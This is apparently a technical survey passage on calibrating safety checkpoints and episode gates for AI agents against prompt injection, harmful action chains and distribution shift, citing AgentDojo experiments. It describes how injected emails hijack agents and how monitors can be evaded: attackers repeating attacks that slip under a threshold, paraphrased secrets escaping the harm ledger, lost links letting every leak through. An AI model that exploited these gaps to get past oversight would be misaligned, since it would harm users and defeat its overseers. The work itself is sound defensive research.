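Rahman and colleagues describe a fixed rule as the limit of their method as the budget shrinks to zero. But with a finite calibration set, the checkpoint has to block everything once the budget drops below 1/(n + 1). A fixed rule can still allow trusted values because its guarantee is based on where the values come from, not on counting cases.

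Both approaches sometimes have to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues found that a version of FIDES that gave the planning model the rules needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than the original. One reason is that a user can approve a source once instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of ten. A checkpoint that checks each argument separately lacks this shortcut, and the replay didn't measure how many decisions the checkpoint would pass to people.

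A company could also combine the two approaches by using the origin labels as a score, with 0 for a trusted account and 1 for an untrusted one. Calibration would then test whether the labels are reliable enough. With 199 labelled accounts and a 1% budget, the checkpoint could allow accounts with a trusted label if at most one such account in the sample was a violation. With two or more, it would have to block every account until the company improved the labels or collected more data.

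## What changes when harm builds up over many steps?

An agent can have a very low rate of harmful steps and still do harm in a large share of its runs, because one bad step can make a run of twenty steps harmful. To limit the share of harmful runs, the company has to treat each complete run, or episode, as one case. The ordinary rule then applies unchanged, and the steps inside an episode can depend on each other in any way. But even a long episode provides only one labelled case. In the main test on recorded attacks, the method also had to stop at least half of all episodes to meet a 5% budget.

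### From steps to episodes

Suppose the company's agent runs 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each. A 1% limit on harmful steps allows 200 of the 20,000 steps to be harmful. The share of episodes that contain a harmful step could then range from 1%, if the 200 steps fill ten episodes, to 20%, if each falls in a different episode. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected share would be $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

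The step rate alone doesn't determine which of these figures applies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The whole run succeeds half the time if the same coin toss decides both steps, but never if the second step succeeds only when the first fails. Early errors often cause later ones, which concentrates failures in fewer episodes. But an attacker who needs only one payment has no reason to cause a second failure in the same episode, so attacks may spread failures across more episodes.

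The company could divide its budget by the number of steps. If at most 0.05% of steps do harm, at most 1% of 20-step episodes can go wrong, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of each step's chance. *TRACE* (2026) applies the same sum to long conversations. However, dividing the budget saves no labelling, since a budget of 0.05% requires 1,999 labelled steps, which take 100 episodes to collect, while calibrating on episodes directly requires 99. It also treats steps as exchangeable, although each one depends on those before it.

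Dividing the budget also fails when no single step looks harmful. An agent may read a private file, copy a line into a note and later email the note to an outsider. If reviewers judge each call on its own, they may label all three harmless, making the measured rate of harmful steps zero. *SEAM* (2026) defines this kind of harm for agents that operate a computer as cases where the request and every screen are harmless, but carrying out the task harms the user. In tests of coding agents, *SABER* (2026) found harm from sequences of individually plausible actions in 21.0% of runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

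### A record of harm that never shrinks

CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget) applies conformal risk control to whole episodes. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) starts with a ledger of harmful events, which the user defines in advance. The ledger covers every action the agent has carried out, so it can link an email to a file the agent read ten steps earlier. Events stay in the ledger once they are recorded.

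A gate scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the score is above the threshold, the run ends before that action and a person or a sandbox takes over. Otherwise, the run continues. The episode's loss is 1 if the ledger contains any event when the run ends, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary rule then sets the threshold, using recorded episodes as the calibration cases.

Suppose an episode has five steps with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The agent reads a private certificate in the second step and emails it to an outsider in the fourth. At a threshold of 0.2, the gate stops the agent before it reads the certificate, and at 0.5, before it sends the email. The loss is 0 in both cases. At 0.7, the whole episode runs and the loss is 1.

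The loss is monotone because a higher threshold can only make the run longer, and a longer run can't remove an event already recorded. The harmful-step rate is not monotone. If a run's only harmful step is its fourth, the rate is 25% after that step and falls to 5% after 16 more steps. A loss that gave the agent credit for repairing damage could also fall as the run continued, so the guarantee would not cover it.

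The proof requires the recorded episodes and the next one to be exchangeable, but steps within an episode can depend on each other. This is because the proof reorders only complete episodes, and the loss at each threshold is a fixed function of a complete episode. For example, an injected email at step 3 can determine everything the agent does afterwards without invalidating the proof.

Calibration uses episodes recorded without a gate. For each threshold, the company replays the record up to the first action that the gate would have rejected. This gives the right loss because the gate does nothing the agent can see before that point, so the agent would have behaved the same way with the gate in place. The method fails if the gate sends warnings, lets the agent retry, or replaces a hijacked account and carries on. The agent's later steps would then differ from the recorded ones, and the company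 would need new recordings made with that gate.

### Giving the gate the right history

A gate that checks only the proposed email can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary message. Yu and colleagues calculate how many harmless emails such a gate must block. Suppose 20% of episodes end in a leak, and the leaks and the harmless emails get the same scores throughout. To keep leaks to at most 5% of episodes, the gate can let through at most a quarter of them, so it must also block at least three-quarters of the harmless emails.

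G-CARB is a version of CARB that selects which earlier records the scorer receives. It links two records if they share an identifier, one is a declared input to the other, or exact text from one reappears in the other. If a chain of links connects a private source to a proposed outgoing action, the scorer receives the records on that chain. Otherwise, it receives the proposed action and the records that lead to it. The ledger still covers the entire run.

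The scorer is a fixed sum of points. An action that sends data outside adds 0.25, and a chain from a private source to that action adds 0.52. An earlier private record adds 0.10 even if nothing connects it to the action. A scorer that receives the full history therefore tends to give higher scores as private records accumulate.

### What happened on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues recorded 984 AgentDojo episodes for each of two open 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split each set into calibration and test halves 200 times. Their ledger covered private data leaks, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. With no gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's contained at least one of these.

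For comparison, they calibrated a harmful-step rate. The loss for an episode with harm was 1 divided by the number of steps executed, and the rule used a running maximum to make this loss monotone. This baseline resembles the per-step control in *CORA* but does not reproduce that system. The last column of the next table comes from a version of CARB whose scorer received randomly selected earlier records.

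| Model and budget | Harmful-step rate, step calibration | Harmful episodes, step calibration | Harmful episodes, episode calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% |

Step calibration kept the step rate within budget every time, but the share of harmful episodes always exceeded the budget. At three of the four settings, that share was the same as with no gate. Episode calibration kept the average share of harmful episodes within budget at all four settings, though individual splits can still exceed it.

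The dilution would have been greater in longer tasks. The step rate of 2.7% is about a fifth of the 13.3% share of episodes that were harmful, so harmful episodes were typically only about five steps long. If they had been 20 steps long, the same share of harmful episodes would have produced a step rate below 1%.

The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the step-rate rule used only the proposed action while the others also used some history. This probably matters little at the three settings where the rule gave the same results as having no gate. The step rate there was well within budget even when every harmful episode ran to the end, so there would have been little need for the rule to stop anything, even with a better score.

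### The cost in stopped work

The next table shows how much episode calibration reduced task completion, again using randomly selected earlier records. A completed task is one the agent finished before any handover to a person.

| Budget | Qwen2.5 episodes stopped | Qwen2.5 tasks completed | Qwen3 episodes stopped | Qwen3 tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 100% | 0% |
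| 5% | 51.5% | 16.8% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 33.2% | 26.1% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 0% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

The gate stopped nearly every episode because the scorer gave some harmful actions such low scores that the threshold had to exclude most ordinary work too. A perfect gate could have met the 5% budget by stopping about 8% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 18% of Qwen3's. The calibration set was large enough, since 492 episodes can support a budget of 0.2%.

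Selecting records by their links worked better than using the full history. At the 5% budget, Qwen2.5 completed 10 percentage points more tasks, and the scorer used fewer than half as many records. But a random selection of the same size did about as well, probably because leaving out any private or injected records lowers the score and prevents some needless stops. The AgentDojo results therefore support giving this scorer less history, but they provide no evidence that the links identify the right history.

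That evidence comes only from artificial episodes. In one set, Yu and colleagues mixed 80 leaks with 240 similar episodes that leaked nothing. Every calibrated gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the other episodes, while a gate given the full history stopped a third of them and a gate given a random selection stopped two-thirds. In a second set, a gate that saw only the proposed action did as well as G-CARB.

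The links between steps are also easy to lose. In a test that removed both the recorded links and the exact matching text but kept the old threshold, every leak got through. The ledger has a similar weakness. It detects leaks of private data by looking for exact copies of a marker, so an agent that paraphrased a secret could leak it unrecorded. The guarantee covers only the harms the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked how many it misses.

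### One score for the whole run

Calibrating on whole sequences began in robotics, before CARB. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose several next steps and rate its confidence in each. The robot acted if only one option passed a calibrated cut-off and otherwise asked a person to choose. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step.

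The lowest confidence value in a sequence passes a cut-off exactly when all the values pass, so the robot could apply the sequence's cut-off at each step without knowing what came next. CARB's gate works the same way but scores suspicion instead of confidence, so an episode runs to the end only if its highest score is at or below the threshold. *TRACER* (2026), which estimates uncertainty over an agent's whole run, also relies on a maximum because failures tend to come from a few critical moments that an average would hide.

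Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, add up suspicion instead. If step j has the score $S_j$, the run's score is

$$S = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-S_j).$$

Twenty steps that each score 0.05 give the run a score of 0.64, the same as one step at 0.64 with the rest at zero. Combining scores this way can catch a run in which many small doubts add up, such as a weak search result followed by an unreliable calculation. It also makes long runs look more suspect than short ones, even when every step is harmless. The guarantee holds with either kind of score, but a poor choice leads to more interventions.

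The loss in ToolChain-CRC is 1 if the run failed at any step and the system accepted it. A rejected run has zero loss. This loss suits an agent that looks things up and then answers, because a withheld answer does no harm. But if an agent pays the wrong supplier before the system rejects the run, the loss is still zero, whereas CARB would count the payment. ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can interrupt a run, but the alarm's guarantee limits false alarms rather than missed harm.

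In the most realistic of their tests, Opoku and Banahene ran an agent that retrieved passages, sometimes used a counting tool and then answered. It used fixed programs instead of a language model. They made the tasks harder after calibration, so the exact guarantee no longer applied. The target was 8%:

| What the rule calibrated | Failed runs accepted, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
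| Request and retrieval | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed calibration | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for the change | 5.5% |

Calibrating the whole run was not enough by itself, since the fixed version had nearly three times the target risk. The adjusted version met the target but intervened in 86.4% of runs. It accepted failed runs in 5.5% of all cases, which is about 40% of the 13.6% it accepted. Retrieval errors occurred in 91.4% of the harder tasks, so any rule would have had few good runs to accept.

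### Spending one budget as the run proceeds

An episode budget could also shrink as the agent acts. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes deducting from the budget each time an agent gets permission for an action that could do irreversible harm, but not for work inside a secure sandbox. With an episode budget of 1%, the agent could take ten actions that each carry a risk of at most 0.1%, and then it would have to stop. The total risk stays within 1% even if the failures depend on each other.

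Each action's risk limit is hard to certify because it has to hold given everything that has happened in the run so far, including the reasons for choosing that action. Wang gives an example in which half of the possible actions are safe and half have a risk of 2r. The average risk is r, but an agent that tends to pick the risky ones can face 2r every time. Conformal risk control bounds only the average, so it can't certify these limits without further assumptions. CARB avoids the problem by calibrating the complete stopping rule on complete episodes.

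### Which kind of harm occurred

An episode budget may not show what kind of harm occurred, just as a budget for a whole tool call may not show which argument failed. CARB's ledger in the AgentDojo test assigns the same loss to an unwanted message and a stolen payment, so with a 5% budget, every harmful episode could involve money.

The company therefore has to choose a unit of time and a kind of harm separately. Rahman and colleagues call the two choices complementary. Suppose each of the 1,000 episodes has 20 calls, four of which are payments, and each call has eight arguments. The table shows the worst outcomes that four different 1% limits allow, ignoring the small correction for sample size.

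| What the 1% limit covers | Most accounts hijacked | Most episodes with a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments | 40% | 100% |
| Calls with any violation | 5% | 20% |
| Accounts | 1% | 4% |
| Episodes with any violation | 1% | 1% |

The last row looks safe only because the payments are spread evenly. If all the payments were in 200 of the episodes, ten bad episodes would be 5% of those that handle money. To control that rate, the company can calibrate on episodes that contain a payment and give a loss of 1 to any in which a hijacked account gets through. If it applies the resulting threshold to every episode, it doesn't need to know in advance which ones will include a payment.

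A 1% budget would then require 99 recorded episodes with payments, but the company's original log of 1,000 calls would contain only 50 episodes of this length.

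## What is left of the guarantee when inputs change or an attacker chooses them?

When inputs change, the risk can exceed the budget by as much as the size of the change, which the company usually can't measure. Unless it labels new cases or can justify an assumption about the change, it has only past tests to rely on. In those tests, using a separate threshold for each role kept risk within budget on new models and attacks, while a single threshold often let too many violations through. An attacker who can keep trying is a harder problem, because the bound limits an average over past cases and the attacker can repeat whatever gets through.

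### How deployment breaks exchangeability

The company's labelled calls come from one language model, one set of tools and one group of users. A new model's calls may get different scores, and a new tool may have arguments unlike any in the log. Opoku and Banahene add that the documents an agent searches change over time.

The checkpoint also changes the data, because a live agent reacts when a call is blocked. The company can record a new log with the checkpoint on, but calibrating on that log may give a different threshold, which would change the agent's behaviour again.

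Attackers are the most serious cause of changed inputs because they choose inputs in response to the threshold. With 199 labelled accounts and a 1% limit on average loss, the rule can let through one attack in the calibration set. An attacker who finds that attack and repeats it will succeed every time, although it made up only 0.5% of the calibration set.

### How far the risk can rise

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of new ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event A:

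$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| .$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

For a fixed threshold τ, a 0-or-1 loss equals 1 when the case is a violation and its score is at or below τ. By the definition of the distance, the probability of this event under Q is at most its probability under P plus the distance. The same bound holds for the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1, because the expected loss is the average, over all levels t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t.

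The real threshold depends on the calibration data. If the new case is independent of those data, the inequality holds for the threshold from each possible calibration set, so it also holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\hat\tau)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[L(\hat\tau)] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Rahman and colleagues apply this bound to each role separately. A change in message texts then has no effect on the bound for accounts.

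The bound is useful when the company knows how much has changed. Suppose 5% of payments now come through a new supplier portal and the other 95% are like the old ones. The distance between the old and new payment distributions is then at most 5%, so the limit on risk rises from the 1% budget to 6%. The risk comes close to that limit if the old payments used the full 1% budget and every portal payment is a violation that gets through.

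The company usually doesn't know the distance, and it can't estimate it by comparing raw emails because hardly any email occurs twice. It could instead compare just the scores and violation labels, since the loss depends only on those. But this requires labels for new cases, and a company with enough of them can recalibrate instead. Scores alone can reveal a change but can't rule one out, because they may look the same even when more of the low-scoring arguments are violations.

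Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating the distance anyway and recalibrating when it gets large. In their test, which gradually added noise to the detector's scores, the estimated distance correlated only weakly with the violation rate (0.10 for fixed role thresholds and 0.19 for a single fixed threshold). They report in one place that the fixed role thresholds exceeded a 2% budget once the distance reached about 0.41, but in another that these thresholds never exceeded 1%. Either way, the bound was very loose, since it allows a risk of 43% at that distance.

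Opoku and Banahene replace total variation with a distance between numerical summaries of the runs, which requires them to assume that similar runs carry similar risks. On a simulated stream of harder tasks, they estimated the terms of their bound and got a margin of 67.5 percentage points, while the measured risk was 0.3%. They present the margin as a warning sign rather than a guarantee.

### Reweighting the old cases

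A company can do better if only the mix of inputs changes. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the chance that a given input is a violation stays the same. Each calibration case then gets a weight w(x), the probability of its input x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For a new input x, the rule picks the highest threshold that satisfies

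$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)L_i(\tau) + w(x)B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha .$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose payments rise from a fifth to half of the company's calls. Each of the 200 logged payments gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the other 800 calls gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls to 640. For a new payment, the smallest certifiable budget rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%.

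The company rarely knows the weights this precisely. It can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converting the classifier's probabilities into weights. This doesn't require labels for harm. But weighting can't help with a tool that never appears in the old log, because there are no old cases to weight. It also fails if attackers start to imitate a supplier whose emails used to be safe, because the same kind of input is then more dangerous than it was in the log.

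Wang and colleagues' method for a changing mix of subgroups also relies on a classifier. One version needs the classifier's probabilities to be right only on average over a batch of new inputs, which is easier than getting each one right. When the subgroups are unknown, they give more weight to calibration cases whose numerical representations resemble the new input's. Similar representations didn't always mean the same subgroup, so they discard the least similar cases. In a test on detecting made-up answers, the share detected stayed close to the target as the mix of questions changed, but it varied widely with a single threshold.

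### The same question with a different score

Reweighting can't help if the inputs stay the same and the scores change. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with messages from supposed peer models that all gave the same wrong answer. The share of answer sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. When the peers agreed on the right answer, it rose to about 94%.

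A question is equally likely before and after the peers appear, so its weight is 1 and the weighted rule gives the same threshold as before. The company could treat the peers' messages as part of the input, but an attacker can change those messages at will, so the company has no fixed new distribution from which to compute weights.

Overall coverage also fell less than coverage on the worst-hit questions. Hu and Su pooled the four models' probabilities into one system and examined the tenth of questions on which it gave the right answer just enough probability to be included in the set. Coverage on those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. When wrong peers appeared on only a chosen tenth of all questions, coverage on that tenth fell by 40 percentage points, but overall coverage fell by only four.

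The pooled system was meant to act only when one answer remained in the set, and to ask a person otherwise. When the peers changed its top answer from right to wrong, it acted on a wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, this happened 71% of the time. That model had also been more confident than the others before the peers appeared.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%. This calibration also requires the company to know in advance what pressure to expect. The experiments tested answer sets rather than tool calls, on models that are small by current standards. The same weakness could affect a checkpoint whose score comes from a language model that reads the attacker's text.

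### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. Adaptive conformal inference makes the threshold stricter after a harmful outcome and slightly looser after a harmless one. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compares this kind of adjustment with fixed thresholds, using a target for the average loss among released outputs.

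Online adjustment worked well when inputs changed gradually. When the later part of each dataset served as the test, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and adjusted thresholds in only one. When the study made the test data harder by repeating high-loss examples up to three times, the share of fixed thresholds that missed the target rose from 8% to 56%, while the share for adjusted thresholds stayed below 12%.

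The harder test moved each threshold from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, or from trivia to questions people had typed into Google. Fixed thresholds missed the target of 10% average loss in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did online adjustment at each of seven step sizes. In the few runs that met the target, almost no outputs were released. The average loss before any filtering was between 40% and 84% on the new datasets, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs.

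The result is weaker evidence against online adjustment than it appears, because the published formula moves the threshold in the wrong direction. The system releases outputs with reliability scores at or above the threshold, but the formula lowers the threshold after errors, so the system releases more. The results are consistent with this mistake. At the main step size, the rule released at least 90% of outputs in half of the transfers, with an average loss of 43% to 73%. In five other transfers, it withheld at least 75% of outputs.

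A corrected formula would still miss this target because it would control only the joint rate. If that rate settles at 10% and the system releases a quarter of its outputs, the released outputs have an average loss of 40%.

The study's alternative is a monitor that receives the outcome of every output, including those it withholds. For each threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the average risk so far, and it releases outputs only at thresholds whose bound is within the target. It met the target on all 16 transfers, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But someone has to check every output, which removes much of the reason for using an automatic filter.

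The study also proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives feedback only on released outputs. The proof uses an opponent who makes the first released output wrong. The same opponent would defeat the monitor just as easily, because the monitor also has to decide before the outcome is known. Full feedback helps the monitor detect a change sooner, but it can't protect the next output from an opponent who has waited for the system to become less strict.

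### Role thresholds on new models and attacks

Rahman and colleagues tested thresholds on eight combinations of new attacks and new language models, with a 2% limit on violations among target arguments. They first kept the old thresholds, then recalibrated with labelled cases from the new conditions. The figures below are averages over 20 random splits.

| Threshold | Tests within the limit | Worst violation rate |
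|---|---|---|
| Old, one for the whole call, conformal | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Old, one for all arguments, fixed | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Old, one per role, fixed | 100% | 0.0% |
| Old, one per role, conformal | 100% | 0.0% |
| Recalibrated, one per role, without the conformal step | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Recalibrated, one per role, conformal | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With the old thresholds, the conformal step made no difference once each role had its own threshold. The whole-call threshold also had a looser budget of 10%, so dilution alone does not explain its low score. The role thresholds were strict enough to leave a wide margin, which is probably why they still worked after the change.

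The conformal step made a difference after recalibration, when the thresholds moved closer to the limit. With 200 labelled targets, a plain 2% average allows four violations. By the counting argument behind the ordinary rule, the expected rate on the next target is then 5/201, or about 2.5%. The conformal rule allows three violations, for an expected rate just under 2%. The measured gap between the two rules was larger, perhaps because many attacks had tied scores, so excluding one more violation meant excluding all those tied with it.

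In another experiment, they calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four suites and tested on the fourth, which had different tools. Holding out each suite in turn for each of six models gave 24 tests.

| Old threshold | Tests within the 2% limit | Worst violation rate | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all arguments, fixed | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One for the whole call, conformal | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
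| One per role, fixed | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One per role, conformal | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Here the conformal step helped even without recalibration, but it also blocked more harmless arguments than any other method, so it may have done better because it was stricter. No guarantee covered any of these 24 tests, because the tools had changed.

Rahman and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used unfamiliar kinds of attack and chose the successful ones that were hardest to detect. Violations got through in 3.6% to 6.5% of targets with a single fixed threshold, and in none with role thresholds. But this attacker chose from only a few candidates, and the tests excluded stronger automated methods of searching for attacks.

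The role thresholds looked less practical against attacks that the detector mostly failed to recognise. With a single old threshold, the violation rate averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds cut the average to 0.04%, but they blocked or changed 84% of harmless arguments. A better detector reduced that share to 64%. Recalibration can restore the bound after an attack changes, but it needs labelled examples of the new attack.

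### How often attacks happen

As in the earlier example of one changed account in 1,000, a budget that covers all accounts is easy to meet when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of accounts that attackers target and $V_{\text{att}}$ the share of those attacks that get through. An account that nobody attacks can't be a violation, so the overall rate is

$$V = \pi V_{\text{att}} .$$

With a 1% budget, at most about 1.1% of attacks can get through if attackers target 91% of accounts, the average in Rahman and colleagues' data. Up to a tenth can get through if they target 10% of accounts, and up to half if they target 2%. If they target 1% or fewer, every attack can succeed.

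A company that calibrates in a quiet period can therefore be badly exposed later. Suppose attackers change 0.5% of accounts and, with a 1% budget, the rule allows everything. If a campaign then raises the attack rate to 30%, the risk also rises to 30%. The total variation distance is 29.5 percentage points, so the earlier bound is 30.5%, just above the actual risk.

Calibrating only on attacked accounts removes the problem, because the budget then limits $V_{\text{att}}$ itself, however common attacks of the same kind become. The limit may not hold if attacks become more effective.

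### When the labels are wrong

The bound covers violations as the reviewers or an automatic judge label them. Opoku and Banahene, for example, allow the labels to come from people, known answers, fixed checks or another model. If a judge misses 20% of violations whatever their score, the labelled loss is on average only 80% of the true loss. A 1% bound on the labelled loss then becomes

$$\frac{1\%}{1-0.2}=1.25\%$$

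for the true one. The company can restore the 1% limit by calibrating to 0.8%, which requires at least 124 labelled cases instead of 99.

The error is much larger if the judge misses the same violations as the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments are violations and the judge misses the 20 with the lowest detector scores. With a 1% budget, the rule lets nine labelled violations through. The 20 missed ones score even lower, so they also get through, and the true rate is 2.9%. The judge misses 20% of all violations but 69% of those that get through.

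A company should therefore have people check some of the arguments that the checkpoint would allow, rather than rely on the judge's overall accuracy. If the judge instead labels harmless arguments as violations, the mistake is safer because it makes the threshold stricter, though the checkpoint then blocks more honest payments.

### Changing the agent on purpose

A company that retrains its agent causes the shift itself, so it may know the weights exactly. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this to decide how far a new agent's policy (its probabilities for its possible actions) may depart from that of an old agent whose risk is already acceptable.

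Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the old agent takes action a in situation x, and $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ the probability for the new one. The method caps the new probability at β times the old one and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto \min\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

Suppose the old agent pays an invoice without asking 1% of the time and the new one does so 20% of the time. With β = 5, the cap on paying without asking is 5%. The new agent asks first 80% of the time, which is below the cap for asking first, so after rescaling it pays without asking 5/85, or about 6%, of the time.

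To choose β, the method starts with a very low cap, at which the agent behaves like the old one, and raises it step by step. At each step, it reweights the old agent's recorded losses by how much more or less often the capped agent would take each action. It also adds an allowance for the unseen case. It stops before the weighted average exceeds α. For losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le \alpha+\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}\,\varepsilon,$$

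where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. This extra term matters for small budgets. If β typically changes by 1%, a 1% budget becomes a limit of almost 2%.

The proof assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute after several rounds of retraining, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. The company also needs the probability that each agent assigns to each action. If the old agent never used a tool, the cap stops the new agent from using it.

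In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecule design. Without a limit on invalid proposals, more than 80% soon broke the rules for valid sequences. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In tests on choosing training data, the method met a limit of 20%. These limits are far looser than a 1% budget for payments.

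The method also assumes that the situations the agent faces don't change, so it covers a company that retrains its agent, but not an attacker who changes the emails the agent reads.
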